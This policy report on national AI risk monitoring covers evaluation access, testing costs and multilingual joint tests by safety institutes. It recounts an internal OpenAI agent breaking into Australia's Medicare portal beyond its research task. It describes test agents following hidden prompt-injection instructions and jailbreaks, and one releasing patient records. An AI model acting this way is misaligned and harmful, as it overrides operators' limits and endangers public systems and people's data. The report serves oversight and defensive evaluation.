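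A yearly report on AI goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By the end of the year, the best models often finished tasks that would take a person a day or more. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because "reliably" is a stricter standard than "often", but a ministry that based its plans on the February figure would have been badly out of date by December. The report also relies partly on the companies it examines. For example, its finding that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks is based on security analyses by AI developers.

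The UN General Assembly created its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and appointed its forty members in February 2026, over the objection of the United States. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. Each year they are to summarise existing research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, excluding military uses. Every UN member state could vote on the appointments, so Kenya and Indonesia have a more formal say in this panel than in the International AI Safety Report. But neither can make a developer hand over its records, and neither could have warned Australia about a breach that OpenAI had not yet found.

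### Capability scores and incident records

Capability indices reflect change faster because their maintainers can add a model as soon as someone has tested it. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows how fast frontier models are improving and how far open-weight models trail them. It is a poor guide to whether a model has become good at a particular dangerous task, since it averages strengths and weaknesses into a single number. It also leaves out models that companies have not released.

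Incident databases record harm that has already happened. Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit cases, mostly from news reports, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects incidents from the news automatically. Both include a case only after someone has noticed it and written about it, so Kenya may have few entries because few journalists there cover AI, or because they write in Swahili.

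The records are more useful for spotting a pattern early. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore says OpenAI reported the hack of Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. Any government could have written to OpenAI the next day to ask whether OpenAI's agents had also entered public systems in its country. Asking would have taken almost no effort, though OpenAI would have needed some weeks to answer because it had not yet found the Australian breach.

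### How much time a warning gives

A new capability often appears first in a model that only its developer or a few chosen customers can use, as with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The developer can watch those customers and cut them off. Once an open-weight model has the same capability, nobody can take it back. A government can use the interval to strengthen its hospitals, payment systems and ministries:

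preparation time = lag − time needed to secure public systems

A positive result means the government has time to spare, while a negative one means attackers will have the capability before the government finishes the work.

Estimates of the lag between open and closed models differ by more than a factor of two. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of seventeen benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably measure general ability better.

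The time needed to secure public systems varies widely between countries, so the values below are only assumptions. In the comfortable case, the government needs three months because it already knows what software it runs. In the failing case, it needs six months because it first has to find its old systems.

| | Comfortable case | Failing case |
|---|---|---|
| Lag until an open-weight model catches up | 9 months | 4 months |
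| Time needed to secure public systems | 3 months | 6 months |
| Preparation time | 6 months to spare | 2 months too late |
| The same, if the government hears of the capability 3 months late | 3 months to spare | 5 months too late |

Planning with the shorter lag is safer, because four months is an average, so some capabilities will spread sooner, and being ready too early does much less harm than being ready too late. Attackers also don't need a model as capable as the frontier ones. A report of 29 October 2026, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, describes how GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. The work cost roughly $1,000, which would deter few criminals.

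Months of preparation are also of little use to an agency that cannot patch its systems within days. On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Australian agencies took several websites down to patch them, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, although SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no mass exploitation. An agency that patches once a month would have been exposed for most of that month.

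Much of the official advice on shortening this time is inexpensive to follow. Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, wants boards to accept that online services will sometimes go down briefly for urgent repairs. An advisory under Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework warns that frontier AI makes known flaws and old systems more dangerous. It also tells agencies that they don't need the most advanced models to stay protected, as iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports. That is good news for Kenya or Indonesia, but it is only partly right, because fast patching only deals with published flaws. A flaw in a government's own website stays open until someone looks for it. Tony Burke, Australia's cybersecurity minister, has since said the government should use AI to find such flaws before others do.

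The calculation also assumes that a restricted model does no harm until others have copied it. In the Australian case, the restricted model itself caused the harm, so there was no lag.

### The Medicare breach

Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, has a website for statistics on medical spending. In June 2026, OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI usually puts on its public models. The events that followed are unusually well documented because the government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline.

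The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the Medicare portal by making the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or a password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

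OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later, during a routine check of the inbox. They began to validate the flaw after the weekend and confirmed it on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard only nine days after the email.

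Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure. Hollingworth also reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the matter, and promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force.

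Albanese has called the direct effects minor. But the flaw stayed open for about twelve weeks after the agent found it, and a criminal could have found it too. Australia had advantages that most states lack. It has a safety institute and belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The alliance's security agencies warned in the month of the breach that AI could make defences outdated within months, as SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* reports. The warning was right and came on time, but it was general, so Services Australia could not have learned from it that someone had already broken in.

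### Which duty would have shortened the delay

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Different people could have shortened each part of the delay.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI, by monitoring its agents |
| From the record until the email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI, by reporting promptly |
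| From the email until the prime minister's office heard | 10 to 19 September | 9 | The Australian government |

OpenAI may have known somewhat before 12 August, which would shorten the first stage and lengthen the second. Even so, a duty to report promptly would have helped less than one might expect from the public anger about late disclosure. A legal deadline of three days from discovery would have cut the total from 92 days to 66. A duty to monitor agents during training and testing could have saved much more time. If OpenAI had found the breach within a week and reported it within three days, Services Australia would have received the email by 29 June.

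Software can flag an agent that probes a government server, even among billions of runs that nobody could read by hand. In this case the agent tried to get non-public data from one Australian health body before it succeeded at another. Either an alert after the first attempt or stricter limits on what an agent without normal safeguards could reach on the internet might have prevented the breach.

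Australia's existing reporting duties fall mainly on the organisation whose systems or data an attacker has reached, rather than on the AI developer, and in this case that organisation did not know about the breach. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act must give notice of certain data breaches, as OAIC (2024), the country's privacy regulator, explained after an earlier case. Businesses must report ransomware incidents and payments under the Cyber Security Act 2024, which the Department of Home Affairs lists among its completed reforms. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to tell anyone, and said they would welcome a law, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

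A reporting duty also needs a suitable trigger. If it covered only serious damage, OpenAI would not have had to report the Medicare portal incident, which did little damage. California's law had this weakness and did not cover the Hugging Face hack. A better trigger is unauthorised access to a real system, whatever the agent did there. This would produce more reports of trivial events, so an agency with few staff would need a way to sort them.

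The government's own nine-day delay matters less, but it fits a longer pattern of slow reporting. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports an audit's finding that Services Australia took 50 days or more to notify the privacy regulator of 117 of the 165 data breaches it reported over seven years. The auditor also recommended arrangements to tell the agency promptly when other organisations leak Medicare numbers. Those arrangements would not have covered the OpenAI case, in which no personal data is known to have leaked, but the recommendation shows officials already knew that the agency relied on others to tell it about such problems.

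### What Australia has proposed

The government ordered a rapid review on 24 September. Its remit, in PM&C's *Terms of Reference* (from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet), covered reporting thresholds, the obligations of AI companies and the way information moves between agencies. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all eighteen of the review's recommendations and announced a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six duties for AI companies. They would have to:

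- keep up security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- tell the government about cybersecurity incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- adapt as standards and technology change

None of this is law yet. Although So writes as though the regulator already exists, the government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. The review only recommended that officials consider reporting deadlines, and it set no rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The review also suggested making it a criminal offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm that its model causes.

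The first of the six duties could do the most about a breach like this one, because it covers development as well as deployment. The Medicare agent was never a product, so a law that applied only to models on sale in Australia would not have covered it. The duty's effect will depend largely on whether the bill defines security controls to include monitoring what agents do during training. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the skilled assessors will come from. Finding them would be even harder in Nairobi.

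The delay inside the government is easier to fix, and fixing it needs no new law. A government can publish one address for reports about AI agents, have someone monitor it day and night, and decide in advance whom that person must call. Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya could each do this now and give the address to every large developer, while they work out how to make foreign companies use it.

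## What a government can learn by testing a model itself

A government can test frontier models itself without waiting for reports from developers and foreign institutes. A ministry in Jakarta can buy a subscription and start testing the same afternoon. How much it learns depends on its access to the model, which the developer controls unless the model is open-weight. The table lists six levels of access, starting with the one almost anyone can get.

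| Access | What a tester can find out | What stays unknown | Who grants it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface, such as a chatbot's website | How the finished product answers an ordinary user | How often rare failures happen | The developer, in countries it serves | The developer or its home government |
| Paid programming interface | How often the model fails over thousands of requests | What it could do without safeguards | The developer, to paying customers | The developer or its home government |
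| Pre-release access | Whether the model has obvious dangers before the public can use it | Dangers that take longer than the test period to find | The developer, by invitation | The developer or its home government |
| Version without safeguards | What the model can do when it does not refuse | Whether it is hiding a skill, and how well the public version's safeguards hold | The developer, to a few testers it trusts | The developer or its home government |
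| Internals | Signs that the model is lying or holding back | How the developer's own staff and agents use the model | The developer, rarely | The developer or its home government |
| Open weights | Almost anything about that model | How closed models behave | Nobody, once the developer has published the weights | Nobody, once the tester has a copy |

The home government's power is real: in June 2026, the United States briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

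Both a chatbot's website and the programming interface give black-box access, meaning that testers can only send inputs and see outputs. The programming interface is much better for research because it lets a program send thousands of requests to a named version of the model. On the website, the developer limits the number of questions and can change the model's instructions without notice.

A tester who sends hundreds of harmful requests from one account can look like a criminal. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A ministry can reduce that risk by telling the developer beforehand, but then the developer knows a test is coming.

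Developers mostly decide for themselves when to invite outsiders to test a model before release. In their safety frameworks, Anthropic promises external evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible" (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Developers often give testers little time. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). In three weeks or less, testers usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. A Kenyan institute invited at short notice would need to have its Swahili tests ready.

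A version without safeguards, often called "helpful-only", is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The developer can also switch off the filters that screen requests and answers. Testers can then see much more clearly what the model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. A dishonest tester could use the same version to plan a cyberattack, so developers have good reason to be careful about who gets access.

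Testers can have different degrees of access to a model's internals. They may be able to see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, record the activity inside its network, or train it further to check for hidden skills. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried the methods that need the deepest access on a closed model, according to Charnock and colleagues, so the evidence for those methods comes from open-weight models.

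Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, compared the value of internal access with that of more queries or more computing power. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much of each the auditors had. Queries and computing power mattered more than internal access for estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people, but internal access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to another input. Internal access also helped auditors detect lies by four open-weight language models, although most of the benefit came from the first layer they could see.

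The tests for unequal treatment and swapped answers used small classifiers built for the purpose, so the effect sizes may not carry over to a frontier model. The results still suggest that a ministry with a paid account can measure unequal treatment well but would struggle to catch a developer or a model that is deceiving it. Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which auditors with access to a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while auditors with only a programming interface did not.

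Since March 2026, a few evaluators have worked inside developers' offices. One employee of METR, an American non-profit, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, three researchers had six days at OpenAI. They could not query the main model involved, and Goyal and colleagues say that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

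METR has since begun to receive employee-like access at Anthropic, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that these fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. Employee-level access could expose weak monitoring of the kind behind the Medicare breach, which no test of a finished model would show. None of the evaluators Anthropic named is a government body.

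### Why evidence after release comes too late

A ministry that tests a model through a public or paid interface gets its results only after the developer has decided to release the model. By then businesses have built products on it, criminals have tried it, and the company would lose money and customers by withdrawing it. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found none with documented access to an unreleased version.

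A government that wants to influence a model's release needs test results while the developer can still delay the release or add safeguards. After release, the results can still help a central bank warn bank customers about a new kind of scam or lead a health ministry to refuse to buy a product, and the developer may fix the fault in its next version.

Even a test shortly before release can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is a testing organisation that wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it benefits from this argument. The argument is still right, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were working inside OpenAI.

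### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 is a minimum standard for independent testing from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations. It came out on 4 December 2025, according to the Transluce's *Governance* page; Transluce is the non-profit that founded and chairs the forum. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, a credible independent evaluation needs:

- **access:** open-ended queries at least, and ideally the model's internals
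- **computing power:** enough to explore and repeat tests
- **time:** enough for a thorough assessment
- **analytic freedom:** control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results

A ministry with a paid account, its own staff and a modest budget can probably meet these conditions for a simple test of refusals. But a paid account provides little of the information the standard also recommends that evaluators see, where relevant: the model's standing instructions and known vulnerabilities, details of its training, and the developer's own test results.

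It is harder for researchers to be independent when they rely on a developer's generosity. The Masakhane research community used free credits from OpenAI to test that company's models for Uhura, a set of tests in six African languages, and several of Uhura's authors worked for OpenAI. Adan and colleagues found that none of the access programmes behind the African projects offered long-term access that renewed automatically, and none of the commercial programmes made public its rules on what researchers may publish. None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documented all of AEF-1's conditions, though few academic evaluations anywhere would. The two that came closest were by Sunbird AI in Uganda and a university team in South Africa. Both teams were short of money but did not depend on a provider's goodwill.

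Some critics think the standard is too lenient. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the forum's members have close ties to the AI industry through their funders and former jobs. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) adds that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that the standard cannot deal with an evaluator who softens a report to get invited back.

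Both posts are polemical, but their point about invitations is hard to rebut. The AI Evaluator Forum's later letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), rules out payment that depends on the findings and calls for full editorial control, but this does not remove the fear of losing access. A small country hoping to test the next model before release would have the same reason to soften its criticism of the current one. It can protect itself a little by paying for ordinary access itself and publishing what it finds, whether or not the developer likes the results.

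### What an evaluation costs

The fees for simple tests are low. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports 16,564 requests to eight models, most of them small and cheap, for $5.35 in total. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), six more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, played 408 guessing games for $363, which is less than a day of a researcher's time costs at commercial rates.

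Agents cost far more to test, because each task takes many steps. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) prices one run of GAIA, a test of general assistants, at up to $2,829, and one run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate twenty machine-learning papers, at about $9,500. Testing nine models on nine agent benchmarks cost about $40,000 with a single run of each.

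A government can learn little about an agent's reliability from a single run. On one benchmark, the success rate fell from 60 per cent on one run to 25 per cent when the agent had to succeed on all eight. Running the whole $40,000 exercise eight times would cost about $320,000. Researchers have cut the computing needed for question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, the largest reduction they have achieved is a factor of about 3.5.

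Realistic tests are expensive too. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tried to make automated audits look more like real use, and its main experiments cost about $160,000 in fees. Costs may keep rising. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that benchmarking was getting more expensive overall, even though the price of running a model at a given level of ability was falling.

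Staff are often the larger expense. METR's first assessment inside Anthropic took one person three weeks, while the average safety institute has a few dozen people, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that evaluating new capabilities thoroughly and on time might cost millions of dollars a year. Kenya would struggle to pay for that alone but could easily afford the fees for a test of refusals.

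### A test of fraud requests in two languages

Suppose a ministry sends a model 500 requests for help with fraud in English and 500 in a national language. The model gives harmful help 15 times in English, or 3 per cent, and 30 times in the national language, or 6 per cent. It looks twice as dangerous in the national language, but chance could account for much of the gap. At 95 per cent confidence, the margin of error is

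1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 500 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 500) ≈ 0.026

The estimated gap is therefore 3 percentage points, plus or minus about 2.6. The true gap could plausibly be anything from 0.4 points, which hardly matters, to 5.6 points, which would be a serious failing. The next table shows how a larger sample would improve the estimate, assuming true rates of 3 and 6 per cent.

| Requests in each language | Margin of error | Chance of detecting the gap |
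|---|---|---|
| 500 | ± 2.6 points | 63% |
| 1,000 | ± 1.8 points | 90% |
| 3,300 | ± 1.0 point | over 99% |

A thousand requests in each language would probably be enough to show whether there is a gap, and about 3,300 would measure it to within one percentage point. The ministry can get a more precise estimate from the same number of requests if it uses translations of the same requests in both languages and compares the answers pair by pair. In the best case, where all 15 English failures recur in translation, the margin of error for 500 pairs shrinks to about 1.5 points. But 500 requests made by rewording each of 50 scams ten times contain much less information than 500 different scams, and the formula would make the result look more certain than it is.

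The larger test would still be cheap. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) uses prices of $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output for a mid-range model, and adds 60 per cent for a second model to score the answers. At 200 tokens per request and 500 per answer, all 6,600 requests would cost about $85, including scoring. Some languages need more tokens for the same text, but even three times that sum is small. Reading the answers would take the most work. At two minutes each, one person would need 220 hours, or between five and six weeks full-time.

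Native speakers need to check a random sample of the answers, including those the scoring model passed as harmless, because relying on that model alone could ruin the result. In a 2025 test of agents by the international network, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the scorer, and Adan and colleagues report that disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If a scorer wrongly marked 3 in every 100 harmless Hindi answers as harmful, and made no such mistakes in English, that alone would create almost the whole 3-point gap. A bigger sample would not help, because the same error would affect every batch.

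Even the lower rate may be less reassuring than it looks. If each new wording had an independent 3 per cent chance of success, a criminal who tried twenty would have a 46 per cent chance of getting harmful help at least once. If the chance per wording were 6 per cent, that would rise to 71 per cent.

### Why refusals do not measure what a model can do

The fraud test cannot show whether the model could help someone build a weapon once its safeguards were removed. The ministry has counted how often the model refuses, and a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have answered correctly. Increasing the test to 3,300 requests in each language, or even a million, would make the ministry's estimate of the refusal rate more precise but would not measure what the model can do.

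Asking about weapons instead of fraud would not solve the problem. As with a developer's own tests, a dangerous answer would prove that the model can give one, but testers who got none could not rule that out, because they might not have found the right words.

To estimate the capability itself, testers need a version without safeguards or the means to train the refusals away. They also need specialists who can tell a workable answer from a plausible mistake. Ideally, they would also run a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Free guidance will not teach a new team to do all this. The page for the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* lists expert capability assessments, tests of agents and human uplift studies among the subjects the guidance does not cover. A ministry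 that has run only the fraud test can report that the model refuses less reliably in the ministry's language, but should not call the model safe.

### Open-weight models as a training ground

A new institute can practise nearly all of these methods on open-weight models without anyone's permission. It can read the activity inside a model's network and compare the model before and after removing its refusals. It can also keep the exact version it tested and repeat the work years later, which is difficult with a closed model because the developer may change or retire it.

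The equipment need not be expensive. Hugging Face assumes a price of $2.50 an hour for an H100, a powerful processor used for AI. At that rate, running eight of them continuously for a month would cost $14,400. The largest open-weight models may need more than eight, but a team could learn the methods on smaller models. Sunbird's study of speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu used about 20 hours on high-end processors. Obstacles other than a shortage of hardware can also stop a country from doing its own tests. Adan and colleagues describe a Spanish study of ultrasound scans from five African countries that ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, yet all the analysis was done in Spain.

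Such work has value beyond training. Hospitals and companies build services on open-weight models, as Jacaranda Health does in Kenya, and criminals can use versions with the refusals removed. An institute can test models that people in its country already use or could soon use, in languages the developer may have neglected.

The main weakness of testing open-weight models is that they trail the frontier by several months, so the tests cannot show what the newest closed models can do. Safeguards also differ between developers, so a low refusal rate in Llama is weak evidence of how often Claude refuses. The institute's experience with open models might make a developer more willing to invite it to test a closed one, but the developer is not obliged to do so.

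The institute's options after a bad result are also limited, because nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people already have. If it finds that such a model can help someone attack a payment system, it should tell the system's operators first and give them time to repair it. It should also be careful about publishing how it removed the model's refusals, because anyone with a copy could do the same.

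## Joint testing with other countries' safety institutes

A Kenyan team that has written fraud tests in Swahili can learn more from them if teams elsewhere run the same tests in other languages on the same models. It can also borrow software and scoring rules that it could not afford to develop. Governments have tried joint testing three times through the international network of safety institutes. Kenya had a documented role in two of the three exercises, but the published records don't show Kenya running a model in either.

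### Who belongs to the network

After the Bletchley Park summit of 2023, safety institutes opened in the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada. In November 2024 the American government hosted a meeting in San Francisco that launched a network of these seven members plus Australia, France and Kenya. NIST, the American standards agency, also announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images, but not for testing models.

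In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members adopted the network's present name and made Britain the coordinator. The UK government, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It did not explain why the members had dropped the word "safety", which MLex highlighted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). One likely reason is that Britain and the United States had already removed the word from the names of their own institutes that year. CAISI, the renamed American institute, says one of its aims in this work is to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The new name probably made little difference to Kenya, because both 2025 exercises were already mainly about testing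 methods.

India, Brazil and Indonesia have not joined, although India has a safety institute. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of a meeting in Seoul in July, lists the same ten members as in 2024. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven and place two of them, Kenya and Singapore, in the Global South, although Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world. Kenya joined without a dedicated institute, so Brazil and Indonesia would not necessarily have to create one before asking to join.

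Non-members can use what the network publishes. In July 2026 the network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, completed its first guidance document, which is for new evaluators who want to run existing automated tests (NAAIMES, 2026). Guidance on agents comes next. France's institute added that teams with little money should first identify the decision a test will inform and which result would change it, then start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something.

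### What Kenya's institute is

Researchers disagree about whether Kenya has a safety institute. Segun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute or office. Yet the report on the July 2025 exercise credits its Kiswahili section to "Kenya AISI". Adan and colleagues state that this institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but they cite no source for either. They also state that it has no documented computing power of its own.

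Both accounts may be right. The reports on the 2025 exercises describe the participants as safety institutes and "government mandated offices", so a country could have taken part with an official team but no institute. Stephanie Kasaon appears to be one of the four Kenyan contributors to both exercises. She also co-wrote the paper by Segun and colleagues, which says that Africa had no safety institute, and gave the AI Action Lab as an affiliation.

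Neither the exercise reports nor Adan and colleagues mention a law that created the institute, a budget or a number of staff. It is safest to treat it as a small official team with an unclear legal basis. Such a team can take part in joint tests, but a team without a secure legal basis can disappear when a minister changes.

### The pilot and the multilingual test

The table compares the three exercises. The network had published no others by October 2026.

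| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the multilingual part | Two unnamed agents for fraud and data leaks, two unnamed open models for hacking |
| Languages | 14 on one of three benchmarks | 10 | 9 for fraud and data leaks |
| Material | Three existing benchmarks | 699 prompts, not all of them in every language | 156 fraud and leak tasks in each language, and 119 hacking tasks |
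| Main result | English far ahead of Yoruba and Swahili | Acceptable answers averaged 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other | Agents acted acceptably in about 46% and 23% of the fraud and leak tasks |

The United States, Britain and Singapore ran the pilot. Other members gave "input", but the pilot report does not name them. Adan and colleagues found no documented African role in analysing the Yoruba and Swahili results.

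Singapore led the multilingual exercise of February 2025, which *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The organisers took prompts from three public collections, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). The institutes then produced more than 6,000 translations into nine languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore tested both models with the prompts on its own open-source platform. A third model and native speakers each judged whether the answers were acceptable, and the human verdict counted where the two disagreed.

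The models did slightly worse overall in languages other than English, but the results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. They did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. Korean testers examined 127 jailbreaks that had different outcomes in Korean and English, of which 98 worked only in Korean and 29 only in English. Weaker protection against jailbreaks can therefore affect speakers of a rich country's language as well as Kiswahili speakers.

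For Kiswahili, the choice of model mattered more than the gap with English, since the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. A Kenyan hospital choosing between them would want to know which was better. But Vij and colleagues label them Model A and Model B in the results and don't reveal which is which, explaining that the results were not the main purpose. Anonymity may make it easier for institutes to cooperate with developers, but it removes most of the value of the results for anyone buying a model.

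The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 per cent in Japanese and 15.0 per cent in Telugu. Most often, the model had given harmful information after a warning, and the judge had not flagged it. Kenyan reviewers also found the opposite mistake. One answer began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the judge recorded that the model had not refused. In another case, the model revealed a secret word while refusing to reveal it.

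Translation alone did not make the tests comparable, because what counts as harm depends partly on local law. A Canadian reviewer of the Cantonese answers pointed out that one prompt about violating copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the request was lawful there.

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, had advised the network to choose urgent work where members could achieve more together than separately. Multilingual testing fits that advice because Kenya can check Kiswahili answers that Singapore cannot, and Singapore can supply the platform. Britain led the cybersecurity part of the same exercise, France provided a benchmark, and Japan and South Korea provided translations. Kenya has no recorded role in that part.

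### The test of agents

In July 2025 the institutes moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. Singapore again led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on both. Each agent received a task and a set of simulated tools, such as an email account or a payment service, and could decide which to use. Reviewers then read the full record of its actions.

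Some tasks were openly malicious, such as making a fake identity, and an agent passed only if it refused outright. Other tasks were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or send money. To pass, the agent had to do the task without obeying the instruction. A third group of requests was harmless but careless, such as asking the agent to publish a list of posts, one of which contained a password.

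The larger agent, a closed model, passed between about 33 and 57 per cent of tasks depending on the language, and the smaller open-weight agent between 14 and 35 per cent. In February, models had given acceptable answers up to 99 per cent of the time in their best categories, but the comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different. Agents could also fail without doing harm, either by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to carry out a careless request because of trouble with the tools.

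Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. Canada's team, which handled Farsi, found the smaller agent 8 points better at protecting sensitive information in Farsi than in English. The team concluded that the agent was worse in Farsi at operating the tools it needed to follow a malicious instruction, not more cautious. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. A government that tests a model in a poorly supported language should therefore record why the model failed to do harm, and test again when a better version comes out.

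The larger agent passed 50.6 per cent of tasks in Kiswahili and 57.1 per cent in English. That difference is too small to show that the agent was less safe in Kiswahili, because with 156 tasks in each language the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, treating the two samples as independent. Both agents often did what a malicious user asked. Of 29 malicious requests in Kiswahili involving sensitive information, the larger agent refused six and the smaller one none. Kenya's team also saw the larger agent hand over patient records for "research purposes" without checking who wanted them.

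Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili, the two models used as scorers disagreed with the human reviewers in about 38 and 42 per cent of cases, compared with 10 and 14 per cent on the fraud tasks in French. The Hindi results may be worse than the report's summary suggests. Seah and colleagues give 41 per cent as the smaller scorer's highest overall disagreement rate in any language, but in their Hindi section they give 44 per cent for fraud and 52 per cent for leaks, so the overall Hindi rate must be above 41 per cent.

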